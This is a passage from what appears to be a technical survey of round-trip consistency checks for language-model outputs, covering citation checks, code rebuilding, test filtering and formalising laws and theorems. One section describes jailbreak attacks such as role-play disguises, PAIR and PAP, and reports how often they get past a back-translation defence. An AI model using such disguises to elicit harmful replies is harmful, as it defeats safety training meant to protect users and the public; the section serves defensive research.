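Later methods also withhold the original text from the model that answers the checking questions. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), a small trained model turns the key facts of a text into questions, a language model is given only one question at a time and answers it, and a judging model compares the two sets of facts. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts the factored version to mathematics as a baseline, because a model given its own solution may simply repeat it.

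These checks don't help if the model repeats the same error every time. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that several detectors that use no outside knowledge distinguish stable answers from unstable ones better than they distinguish right from wrong. Those detectors measure the model's uncertainty without generating new questions, but Chain-of-Verification also relies on the model's own knowledge, so it has the same limit. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about engineering, where a model may lack detailed or recent information, and combines the method with document search.

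### Answering again from the cited documents

*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes facts from documents rather than from the model's memory. A large model reads five retrieved passages and writes an answer with citations. A smaller model then answers the same question from only the cited passages, without seeing the first answer. If the two answers share enough pairs of neighbouring words, the first one passes. Otherwise the large model keeps the statements on which both answers agree, receives new passages in place of the rest, and tries again, up to four times in total.

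One of their test questions is who sings "Don't Tell Me What to Do". It has three correct answers, because Marty Stuart, Pam Tillis and the Baby Animals all recorded a song with that title. If the large model names Tillis and the Baby Animals but cites only a passage about Tillis, the small model would probably name only Tillis, and the mismatch would reveal the missing citation.

Hsu and colleagues chose a smaller model because, in their tests, small models gained more from relevant passages than large ones from the same family and were more easily misled by irrelevant passages. Small models also know less, so they have less to rely on when a citation is missing. The researchers compared checking models on QAMPARI, a set of questions with many correct answers, using scores that average answer quality and citation quality.

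| Checking model | GPT-3.5 answers | text-unicorn answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 24.6 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 22.8 | 26.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 23.7 | 27.5 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 22.9 | 26.4 |
| The answering model itself | 22.0 | 27.2 |

The medium-sized model was best in both columns, although text-unicorn, a Google model, checked its own answers almost as well. Restricting the passages mattered more than the choice of model. Without the restriction, the method is little more than resampling with a second model. When the 13B model received everything text-unicorn had read, the score fell from 27.5 to 25.6, losing two thirds of the improvement over no check.

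These scores measure the whole process, including the new passages and the extra attempts, so they don't give $t$ or $f$ for the check itself. Hsu and colleagues also warn that both models can hallucinate at the same time. A fully supported answer can still be wrong if the passages it cites are wrong.

### Inferring an unsafe request from the reply

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that disguises such a request, can still get a harmful reply. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, infer the request from the reply to remove the disguise. The defence works as follows:

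1. The model replies to the user's prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. A second model, which can be small, sees only the reply and guesses the request behind it. If several requests are possible, it has to give the most harmful one.
3. The first model replies to the guessed request.
4. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original reply.

In one example, the prompt hides a request for a theft plan in a role-play about a criminal mastermind, and GPT-3.5 complies. The second model infers the request "Steal from a high-value target" from the reply, and GPT-3.5 refuses that request.

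Hiding the source has a different purpose here, because an attacker controls the source. The guessed request doesn't need to match the original wording, since the model should refuse any plain version of a harmful request. The check therefore compares outputs, and only on whether the model refuses.

Wang and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests with several kinds of attack. The table shows each defence's success rate against two of them, PAIR and PAP, as a percentage. PAIR uses a model to rewrite a prompt until it works, and PAP rewrites the request to sound persuasive. In the "aware" rows, PAIR could try its prompts on the defended system and adapt to it. The direct check asks the model to rate how harmful its own reply is.

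| Attack and model | No defence | Direct check | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 36 | 66 | 88 |
| PAIR aware, GPT-3.5 | 36 | 46 | 76 |
| PAP, GPT-3.5 | 8 | 30 | 70 |
| PAIR, Vicuna 13B | 8 | 32 | 94 |
| PAIR aware, Vicuna 13B | 8 | 6 | 56 |

GPT-3.5 gives a fairer comparison with the direct check than Vicuna, which could hardly rate its own replies. On GPT-3.5, back-translation still led by 22 to 40 points. It relies on refusing, which the model has already learned, whereas the direct check adds the task of rating harm. Back-translation was much weaker when the attacker could adapt, and 44% of such attacks on Vicuna got through. Even these rates may be too favourable, because the PAIR tests counted a defence as successful whenever GPT-4 rated the reply below 10 on a harm scale of 1 to 10.

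Wang and colleagues scored the quality of replies to 80 harmless prompts from 1 to 10, but didn't count false refusals. With the defence, quality fell from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5, from 7.36 to 7.26 for Llama 2 and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna. The defence leaves a reply unchanged unless it refuses, so the false refusal rate can be roughly estimated from these drops. If a refusal scores about 1, the defence refused 8% of the harmless prompts on Vicuna and 1% to 2%, or about one prompt in 80, on each of the other two models.

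Without a filter against bad guesses, the estimate for Vicuna would be 12%. The filter measures how likely the original reply $y$ would be if the guessed request $x'$ had been the real one:

$$l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P\big(y_i \mid x',\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or part of a word) and $N$ is the number of tokens considered. If $l$ is −2 or lower, a typical probability of about 14% or less per token, the defence ignores the guess and returns the original reply. Against PAIR on Vicuna, this filter left the success rate at 94%. A stricter limit of −1 hardly improved the quality of harmless replies and lowered the success rate to 90%.

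Tests on ordinary prompts probably understate how often back-translation refuses harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested other defences on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary benchmark questions raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points, and a classifier that judged the response also raised them. Back-translation may also do badly on such requests because one reply can fit many requests, as "Paris" fits many questions. A parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could receive the same list as someone who wants to make a toxic gas, and the second model is instructed to guess the worst request that fits.

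The defence takes about twice as long as an ordinary reply, or a fifth longer if the model stops after the first 20 tokens of its second reply, which are usually enough to recognise a refusal. It can't help a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests that are stated plainly. Wang and colleagues also expect trouble with replies in code, because the second model may be unable to infer the request from them. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) uses back-translation as a baseline. In its tests, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B each infer requests from their own replies. This removes the need for a second model, but any blind spot in the model then affects both its guess at the request and its decision to refuse.

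## Programs checked by rebuilding them from their description

A program can be run, unlike a translation or a factual answer. Software can therefore test whether code rebuilt from a description behaves like the original, without anyone having to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

### Round-trip correctness

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) uses this idea to measure how good a model is with code. The model describes a few lines from a working, tested program in at most 128 characters. The procedure then replaces these lines with the description, as a to-do comment, and has the same model fill the gap. The round trip succeeds if the program still passes all its tests.

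With $F$ for describing and $G$ for rebuilding, the score of a piece of code $x$ is

$$\text{RTC}(x) \approx \frac{1}{N_F N_G}\sum_{y \sim F(x)}\;\sum_{x' \sim G(y)} \text{sim}(x', x)$$

where $N_F$ is the number of descriptions, $N_G$ is the number of rebuilds from each, and sim is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Allamanis and colleagues use three descriptions and one rebuild of each. In one example, the code forgets the oldest item in a sliding window once the window is full. Gemini Pro's first description left out the condition about the window being full, the second included it, and the third was simply wrong. Only the second led to code that passed, so the score was 1/3.

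Sometimes the surrounding code gives the answer away. A model hardly needs a description to fill in a function called `is_palindrome`. To correct for this, Allamanis and colleagues repeat the rebuild with an empty instruction $\epsilon$ ("TODO: Implement.") and subtract the result:

$$\text{lift}(x) = \text{RTC}(x) - \text{average of } \text{sim}(x', x) \text{ for } x' \sim G(\epsilon)$$

On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, Gemini v1 Pro scored 34.8% with a lift of 19.6 points, so it would have rebuilt about 15% of the functions without a description. The weakest model, PaLM 2-S, had a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions did not help it rebuild the functions.

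Across seven models, round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.96 with ordinary HumanEval scores, which measure how often a model solves a problem from a human-written description. The correlation was also 0.96 on a set of data-science problems. Seven models is a small sample, but three of them were versions of PaLM 2 with the same number of parameters, and both scores ranked those three in the same order, so model size doesn't fully explain the correlation.

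Unlike ordinary benchmarks, this check can use any code that has tests. Allamanis and colleagues took 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source projects and found that scores varied widely between projects. Models did best on a collection of textbook algorithms and worst on a tool that analyses Python code. Before scoring, the researchers threw out about 40% of the candidate pieces because deleting them didn't change any test result, so almost any rebuild would have passed.

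They also warn about leakage, where the model copies the code into the description. They think this is unlikely in models with ordinary training, but expect it could arise naturally if someone trained a model to raise the score, which a later section covers. The 128-character limit wouldn't fully prevent leakage, because some of the pieces were only 32 characters long.

### Checking a single program

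These scores measure a model's average performance on code that already works. Checking one new program is a different problem, because that program may be wrong.

Every starting program in the HumanEval results was correct, so the results give a rough idea of $t$ but no information about $f$. The best model rebuilt 40.2% of the programs, so a check based on a single round trip would have rejected about six in ten correct programs.

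A wrong program can pass this check. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. The model writes a function that divides the sum by the length of the list, without handling the empty list. It then accurately describes its code as "divides the sum of the numbers by how many there are". A second model writes the same function from that description.

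| Input | What the user asked for | First program | Rebuilt program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Empty list | 0 | Division error | Division error |

The two programs agree on every input, so a wrong program passes the check. More test inputs wouldn't help, and neither would a better description, since the description was already faithful to the program. The check compares the two programs' outputs without using the user's request.

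Comparing the description with the request could reveal the fault, but only if a person or a model notices that a case is missing. Rebuilding the program might also expose the fault by luck. Many programmers guard against empty lists out of habit, and a rebuilding model may do the same, which would produce a mismatch. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) cites earlier work that repairs faulty code by translating it into another language and back. In a check, however, a guard added out of habit causes a false alarm whenever the original program was right to leave the case out.

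False alarms are a serious problem with code from real projects. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 40 faulty functions from open-source projects and rebuild each one ten times. Even when they asked for precise descriptions, only 2% of the rebuilt functions behaved like the originals on all the tests. About a third crashed, and they suspect that the model didn't know about other code the functions depend on. All the originals contained a bug, so a mismatch was the right verdict. But because 98% of the rebuilt functions mismatched, correct functions would presumably have failed nearly as often.

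In one of their examples, a function puts a space at the start of a comment unless the comment begins with certain characters. The description doesn't list the characters, so the rebuilt function checks for different ones. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that rebuilds also went wrong when descriptions left out the exact text of a message, a library the code needs, or a rule, such as one that some data must never change. Descriptions that were longer relative to the code led to more faithful rebuilds. But a more detailed description is closer to a copy of the code, and a copy would pass even if the code were wrong.

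An older spreadsheet tool avoided much of this by having conventional software write the explanation instead of the model. In *What It Wants Me To Say* by Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, turns a user's request into Python, and the software translates the Python into numbered steps in English. When Codex wrote new code from those steps, the output was the same about 85% of the time, on both 126 test requests and 191 requests from study participants. The tool covered only common spreadsheet operations, which are easier to describe than functions from large projects.

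The rebuild there was meant to ensure that the steps also worked as instructions. The user did the checking, which was a source-side comparison made by the one person who knew what the request meant. In one scenario, a journalist asks for each astronaut's average mission length, and the steps show that the program counts missions by counting how often "STS" appears. She knows that some missions have other names, so she corrects the step.

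### Clover

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds a third version of the program, called annotations, which specify in formal logic what must be true before the program runs and what will be true afterwards. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the annotations require the list to have at least one element, and the result to be in the list and at least as large as every element. The programs are written in Dafny, a language whose verifier can often prove automatically that code satisfies its annotations.

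Clover compares the code, the annotations and an English description in pairs, in both directions, and a program has to pass all six checks. One check is the ordinary Dafny proof. In each of the others, GPT-4 rebuilds one version from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. The table shows how many of 60 correct textbook programs passed. In the last column, a check counts as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded.

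| Check | Comparison | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code satisfies annotations | Dafny proof | 60 | 60 |
| Annotations to new code | Outputs on five inputs | 53 | 57 |
| Description to new code | Outputs on five inputs | 49 | 56 |
| Description to new annotations | Dafny proof that they are equivalent | 51 | 53 |
| Annotations to new description | GPT-4's judgement | 60 | 60 |
| Code to new description | GPT-4's judgement | 58 | 60 |
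| All six | | 45 | 52 |

Most of the false alarms came from GPT-4's errors in Dafny syntax, so a newer model would probably do better. Clover accepted only 2 of the 60 when it used CodeLlama-34B, an open model of the time that could hardly write Dafny.

Sun and colleagues also made four faulty variants of each program, all of which passed the Dafny proof. Clover accepted none of these 240 variants, even with ten runs. So $t$ is 0.75 or 0.87, and the measured $f$ is zero. The true $f$ could be around 1%, or up to 5% if the four variants of a program tend to pass or fail together. Even at 5%, $t/f$ would be about 17 with ten runs, much higher than for the checks in earlier sections.

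Much of this strength comes from rebuilding the annotations from the description, because a formal proof then determines whether they match the originals. In single runs, this check alone rejected between 73% and 100% of each kind of faulty variant. GPT-4's comparisons of English descriptions were much less effective, as GPT-4 noticed contradictions but often missed omissions. When the annotations were too weak, descriptions rebuilt from them exposed the fault in only 13 of 60 cases over ten runs. This limitation matters for the averaging function, where the fault is an omission.

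If the user's description of that function mentions the empty list, annotations rebuilt from it should mention it too, so they won't match annotations that ignore it. But if the description, the code and the annotations all ignore the empty list, all three agree. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can't detect such an error and say they never saw one in their experiments. But their faulty variants couldn't have produced one, because the set left out the category in which all three versions change together. The zero therefore applies only to faults that put at least two of the versions in conflict.

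In another experiment, closer to real use, GPT-4 wrote both code and annotations for the 60 problems from the description alone, with 20 attempts at each. It got at least one attempt right on 41 problems. Clover accepted a correct attempt on 39 of these, and never accepted an incorrect one on any problem. This is better evidence than the test on hand-made variants, because GPT-4 made these mistakes itself. However, the problems were still simple, and their descriptions were precise enough to determine a single result for every input.

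Clover also found faults in Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python. Of the 50 programs, 33 were simple enough for Clover. It accepted 24, all correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were faulty. Two of the six had another form of the empty-list problem, in which the description allowed empty lists but the annotations required at least one element.

### Tests written separately from the program

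Most programs have no formal annotations, but a model can write tests for them. If it writes the program and the tests separately from the same request, software can run the tests on the program. The tests come from the request rather than the program, so this isn't quite a loop, but the request remains part of the check. A model that fails to handle an empty list in the function may still test for it.

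The model may also make the same mistake twice. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses a formal specification instead of tests. The problem requires at least as many black balls as white ones. The program always picks equal numbers, and the separately written specification also requires equal numbers, so it accepts the program.

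The risk of missing a fault is greater if the model has seen the program. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had the same models write tests. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the request alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written in the conversation where the model had produced the faulty program detected about 14%. When the model could see the program, also giving it the request raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

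Tests written without seeing the program often reached the fault less frequently than tests written with the program in view, yet they detected it more frequently. The tests written with the program in view must often have reached the fault and then treated the wrong result as correct. For the averaging function, such a test might require a division error on an empty list. Even the tests written without seeing the program missed three quarters of the faults, but Konstantinou and colleagues had deliberately chosen faults that are hard to find.

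ConVerTest, from Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, uses programs to check the tests as well. Its aim is to produce reliable tests when no correct program exists yet. It works as follows:

1. The model writes outlines of tests, each with an input and a function call but no expected result.
2. It completes each outline several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common version.
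3. Separately, the model writes several programs and revises them with Chain-of-Verification, the method from the previous section in which a model questions its own draft.
4. Software runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. One program from the best group becomes the reference, and ConVerTest discards every test that it fails.

The score for choosing the best group is

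$$\text{score} = \text{tests passed} \times \sqrt{\text{programs in the group}}$$

A group of four programs that pass 9 tests scores 18, and a group of nine programs that pass 5 tests scores 15. Without the square root, the larger group would win by 45 to 36, even though its programs pass fewer tests.

Taherkhani and colleagues tried this on two sets of Python problems, BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP. A test is valid if a known correct program passes it. The first three columns of numbers show the percentage of valid tests when the model writes them in one step, after the vote in step 2, and after the final filter. The last two show how the filter affects valid and invalid tests. The $f$ values are approximate and are calculated from the published percentages.

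| Model and problems | One step | After vote | After filter | $t$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B, BigCodeBench | 35 | 51 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 62 | 76 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5-Mini, BigCodeBench | 61 | 72 | 86 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 12B, LBPP | 38 | 53 | 84 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-Coder, LBPP | 54 | 73 | 88 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5-Mini, LBPP | 70 | 77 | 84 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

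The filter helped every model, but it helped Gemma, the weakest, the most. Gemma wrote the most invalid tests, and few of them remained. GPT-5-Mini wrote fewer invalid tests, but on LBPP the filter passed about 60% of those left after the vote. This may be because a weak model makes scattered mistakes that rarely match, while a stronger model's remaining mistakes are misunderstandings that also appear in its programs.

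The causes of the invalid tests fit this explanation. Of 100 sampled, 28 required behaviour that wasn't in the request, 12 rested on a misreading of an edge case, and 12 came from an unclear or incomplete request. Taherkhani and colleagues argue that the filter suits such errors because the programs follow the request closely. But a model that adds an unrequested requirement to a test can add the same one to a program.

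They also removed the parts of the method one after another. Without program revision, the filter discarded more valid tests in all six cases, and $t$ fell by 2 to about 12 points, but the share of valid tests in the final set hardly changed. Removing the vote as well usually lowered that share by 2 or 3 points.

Most of the gain in validity came from running the tests against the programs. Even without revision, voting or outlines, this filter raised the share of valid LBPP tests from 38% to 76% for Gemma, from 54% to 89% for Qwen3-Coder and from 70% to 80% for GPT-5-Mini. The outlines mainly helped with variety. When GPT-5-Mini wrote whole tests in one step instead, its LBPP tests reached 65% of program lines, down from 87%.

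### Writing the inverse program

Dai and colleagues try to prevent shared errors by making the second task require a different algorithm. The model writes one program $p$ for the original problem and another program $q$ for the reversed problem, which lists every input that would lead to a given output. Software then checks, among other conditions, that for each input $i$

$$i \in q(p(i)) \quad\text{and}\quad p(i') = p(i) \text{ for every } i' \in q(p(i))$$

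This handles the van problem from the arithmetic section, where the correct answer of 5 vans wasn't enough to recover the original 37 pupils. The forward program gives 5 for 37 pupils. The inverse program lists 33 to 40 for 5 vans, which includes 37, and the forward program gives 5 for every number in that range. If the forward program doesn't round up, it returns 4.625, and a correct inverse program lists no number of pupils for that value.

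It also means the model doesn't have to do the backward calculation itself. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) found that code models are still inconsistent when they predict a program's result and then reconstruct the input from it.

Using 175 recent programming-contest problems, Dai and colleagues measured how likely a program is to be correct when it agrees with another generated item. The chance was on average 16 percentage points higher when that item was an inverse program than when it was the best alternative, across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-4o, the best alternative was a generated specification. Translating the problem into Chinese and solving it again barely helped, presumably because the model wrote the same algorithm with the same mistake.

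Many problems are difficult to reverse. For example, infinitely many lists have an average of 3, so an inverse of the averaging function can return only some of them, and software can't determine whether a missing list is an error. The tool by Dai and colleagues counts such cases as inconclusive and rejects a pair of programs if a third or more of its checks are inconclusive. If no pair agrees, the tool does not choose a program.

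## Legal rules formalised twice and compared by a solver

A solver can compare two texts in formal logic on every possible case, which a set of tests cannot do. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use this to check whether a model has translated a law into logic correctly. Software can use a correct translation to work out what the law requires in a given case, but models often get the translation wrong. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that models' formalisations of legal text remained incomplete or incorrect, and could add assumptions that are not in the text.

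### The loop and the solver

Take a simplified traffic rule: drivers must stop for a school bus if the bus has stopped and its red lights are flashing. The loop has four steps:

1. The model turns the rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, it receives only the formula and describes it in English.
3. In another call, it receives only the description and turns that into a second formula.
4. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the two formulas.

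A correct formula for this rule would be

$$\text{Stopped}(b) \land \text{Flashing}(b) \rightarrow \text{MustStop}(d, b)$$

which means that if bus $b$ has stopped and is flashing its lights, driver $d$ must stop for it.

The solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If it returns UNSAT, no such situation exists, so the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes. If it returns SAT, it has found one, and the rule fails. For example, if the second formula left out the lights, the solver could return a stopped bus with its lights off and a driver who doesn't have to stop.

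Both formulas need the same vocabulary, because a solver treats "Flashing" and "LightsOn" as unrelated terms even when they mean the same thing. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore prepared a fixed list of terms for each area of law and gave it to the model at every step.

They tested 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, which covers hunting and fishing. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each ran the whole loop. Between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the legal code.

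### Finding and repairing the faulty step

A mismatch could come from any of the three translations, so when a rule fails, a model reads the original rule, both formulas and the description, and explains which step first lost some of the meaning. Another call uses that explanation to repair the step, and the loop repeats the steps after it. If the description left out the flashing lights, for instance, the model rewrites the description and formalises it again, but keeps the first formula. The loop allows up to three repairs per rule.

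Amrollahi and colleagues compared this with repairing a random step and with restarting the whole loop. The table shows the percentage of rules that passed in the end. In the last column, which applies only to GPT-5.2, Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else.

| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Own diagnosis | Claude's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
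| Traffic, Claude | 44.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | – |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 | – |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

Diagnosis clearly helped Claude on the traffic rules, but on the wildlife rules its lead over starting again disappeared in two repeat runs. GPT-5.2 did worse with diagnosis than with starting again, because it blamed the first step in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses. Repairing the first step means redoing the other two as well, so GPT-5.2 usually ended up starting again after running a diagnosis.

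Amrollahi and colleagues had instructed the model to examine the first step first and to stop as soon as it found a fault, which explains much of this pattern. When they asked GPT-5.2 to consider all three steps together, the first step's share of the blame fell to 9% on traffic and 16% on wildlife, and most of the blame moved to the third step.

With Claude as the diagnosing model, GPT-5.2's pass rates rose above those of every other method, and the number of model calls per repaired rule fell from 14.6 to 7.9 on traffic and from 26.4 to 6.1 on wildlife. Claude's diagnoses were therefore better at producing agreement, but they weren't necessarily correct. A human annotator who couldn't see the diagnoses chose the same step as Claude for 7 of 11 failed rules from the Claude runs.

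### A condition that disappears

Suppose the model forgets the flashing lights in the first step and writes

$$\text{Stopped}(b) \rightarrow \text{MustStop}(d, b)$$

It then accurately describes this formula as "A driver must stop for a school bus that has stopped". The third step turns the description into the same formula, and the solver returns UNSAT. The rule passes, although it now requires drivers to stop for every parked school bus. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't detect this kind of error.

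The solver compares the first formula $y$ with a second formula $y'$ that the model derives from $y$ alone. Before any repair, the original rule $x$ therefore has no influence on the verdict except through $y$:

$$P(\text{agree} \mid x, y) = P(\text{agree} \mid y)$$

A formula has the same chance of passing the loop whichever rule it was meant to express, so the formula without the lights is as likely to pass for this law, where it is wrong, as for a law about all stopped buses, where it would be correct.

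Better models make this problem worse. If the description and the second formalisation were always perfect, every formula would pass, right or wrong, so $t$ and $f$ would both be 1. The check would then give no information about the first step, which is the one the user cares about.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, measured how close real models come to this. They took correct formulas for simple English sentences and made wrong versions by making one change, such as deleting a condition, reversing an implication or adding a negation. They ran several checks on both, using small models of up to about 7 billion parameters. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA contain short, regular sentences from logic puzzles. LongFaithCheck contains longer sentences that Clark and Katz designed to be difficult. Each cell gives the percentage of correct formulas accepted, then the percentage of wrong ones.

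| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe, formalise again, compare formulas | 90 / 78 | 94 / 84 | 1 / 1 |
| Describe, compare with the original sentence | 53 / 14 | 98 / 2 | 59 / 32 |
| Ask directly whether the formula is right | 80 / 2 | 95 / 2 | 99 / 50 |

On the short sentences, comparing two formulas gave a $t/f$ of only 1.1 to 1.2. On the long ones, the models could get hardly any formulas through the loop, so nearly everything failed. The source-side comparison did much better on all three sets, but asking a single direct question worked at least as well. That result depended on the model, since three models answering the direct question by majority vote accepted 39% of the wrong ProofWriter formulas.

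The weakness is not in the solver, which Clark and Katz's own method also uses. Conventional grammar software derives the possible logical readings of the original sentence, and the solver compares the candidate formula with each of them. This method separated correct formulas from incorrect ones perfectly on all three sets, although Clark and Katz had built the first two from formulas that it already accepted. It abstained on 22% of a larger collection of correct ProofWriter formulas, and needed custom rules for each collection. Statutes would probably cause far more abstentions. Clover, the program checker from the previous section, also included the source in its comparison, by rebuilding the formal annotations from the user's description.

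Another option for law is to formalise the original rule several times and compare the results. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares nine model-written formalisations of each of ten EU provisions. A solver lists the cases that two formalisations decide differently, and selected cases become concrete scenarios. If one formalisation of the school bus rule included the lights and another didn't, the scenario would be a stopped bus with its lights off, and a lawyer could say which formalisation was right. The method misses a condition if every formalisation leaves it out.

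### Why agreement still predicts faithfulness

In the Texas study, drift was less common among rules whose formulas agreed. Amrollahi and colleagues compared each original rule with the description from the second step, using a separate model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They counted a rule as having drifted if the two texts were unrelated or contradictory. By this measure, 16.2% of the rules that passed had drifted, compared with 28.7% of those that failed. Failing rules drifted more in every combination of model, code and repair method.

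Those totals combine all the repair methods, so they count the same rules several times. When each model diagnosed its own failures, the figures were 15.1% and 30.7%. Before any repair, they were 15.1% and 24.1% (reported in an appendix), so the repairs alone don't explain the difference.

We can also estimate $t$ and $f$ from the counts before repair if we treat every rule without drift as correct. There are 453 entries, one for each pairing of rule and model, and 367 of them had not drifted. Of these, 219 passed, so $t = 0.60$. Of the 86 that had drifted, 39 passed, so $f = 0.45$. The ratio $t/f$ is 1.3, and a pass raises the chance that a rule has not drifted from 81% to 85%.

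The solver never receives the original rule, yet its verdict can still predict faithfulness, probably because some rules are hard to translate in any direction. Amrollahi and colleagues looked at 26 rules that no repair method could fix, and found nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions, numerical limits that depend on something else, and concepts missing from the vocabulary. A model that gets an exception wrong in the third step probably got it wrong in the first step too, so a pass is partly a sign that the rule was easy.

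Clark and Katz's edited formulas support this explanation. Each wrong formula differs from a right one by a single change, so it is about as easy to describe and formalise, which made agreement almost useless. The best version of the same loop reached a balanced accuracy of 70% on formulas that models had written themselves for RuleTaker, a similar collection, compared with 55% to 56% on the edited formulas for short sentences. The collections differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

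If difficulty is the explanation, agreement can help decide which rules a lawyer should read first. It protects much less against an isolated slip in an easy rule, such as the missing lights.

The measure of drift can also miss a dropped condition. A duty to stop for every stopped bus includes the duty to stop for flashing ones, so the comparing model would probably label the description "strengthened", which doesn't count as drift. It gave this label to 21.7% of passing rules and 15.5% of failing ones. Amrollahi and colleagues attribute these labels to wordy descriptions of correct formulas. That is plausible, but any rules with dropped conditions could have received the same label.

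One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas from the Claude runs without seeing the solver's verdict, and found 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. The other four each had one detail wrong, such as a limit or a qualification. Passing formulas were faithful more often, as expected, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. If the judgements are right, most of the failures were false alarms.

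### Whether repair weakens the evidence

Repair made many more formulas agree but only slightly reduced the number that were unfaithful. When each model diagnosed its own failures, repairs raised the number of passing rules from 258 to 378 out of 453, while the number that had drifted fell only from 86 to 80.

The loop stops changing a rule once it passes, so the 120 rules that passed only after repair can be examined separately. Of these, 18 (15%) had drifted, the same rate as among the rules that passed without repair. By this measure at least, a pass after repair was about as reliable as a pass before it. But $t/f$ fell slightly, from 1.3 to 1.2, because $f$ rose proportionally more (from 0.45 to 0.71) than $t$ did (from 0.60 to 0.86). A fail became more informative, because the rules that still failed after three repairs drifted more often.

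The repairs seem to have mostly made the two formulas agree without changing the meaning of the first one much. More than half of Claude's diagnoses named the third step, and repairing that step rewrites only the second formula. The first formula, which the user would keep, is unchanged and now passes. The repair has therefore removed a false alarm if the first formula was right, but hidden an error if it was wrong.

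Information can also leak from the first formula into the second, because the diagnosing model has read the first and its explanation guides the rewriting of the second. The model is instructed to mention only the texts on either side of the faulty step, but its explanation can still steer the new formula towards the first.

Diagnosis does use the original rule again, because the diagnosing model compares it with the first formula, but only failed rules are diagnosed. The school bus rule without its flashing lights passes immediately, so no model compares it with the original. Amrollahi and colleagues suggest adding a comparison of meaning to the repair loop, which would help with such rules if it also covered those that pass.

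### Comparing with the original problem in mathematics

Mathematicians face a similar problem when a model translates a theorem into the language of a proof assistant, software that checks proofs mechanically. The software can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the translated theorem is the one the user meant. Several methods therefore translate the formal statement back into English and compare it with the original problem.

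In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024), Li, Wu and colleagues generated ten formal versions of each problem, used software to group the logically equivalent ones, and favoured the largest group. They also translated each version back into English and measured the translation's embedding similarity to the original problem.

One example shows why they wanted both. The problem is to find the product of 0.666… and 6, and the given answer is 4. A correct version sets $x = 2/3$ and $y = 6$ and states that $xy = 4$. Another possible version is just $4 = 4$. The software treats the two as equivalent because both are true, but an English description of $4 = 4$ doesn't mention a product.

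Li and colleagues checked correctness by hand on 400 competition problems. GPT-4's own ranking put a correct version first for 37.5% of them. Back-translation raised this to 39.5%, grouping to 42.0%, and the two combined to 45.3%. Li and colleagues note that embeddings can miss a small change of notation that alters the whole problem, which may be why back-translation alone added so little.

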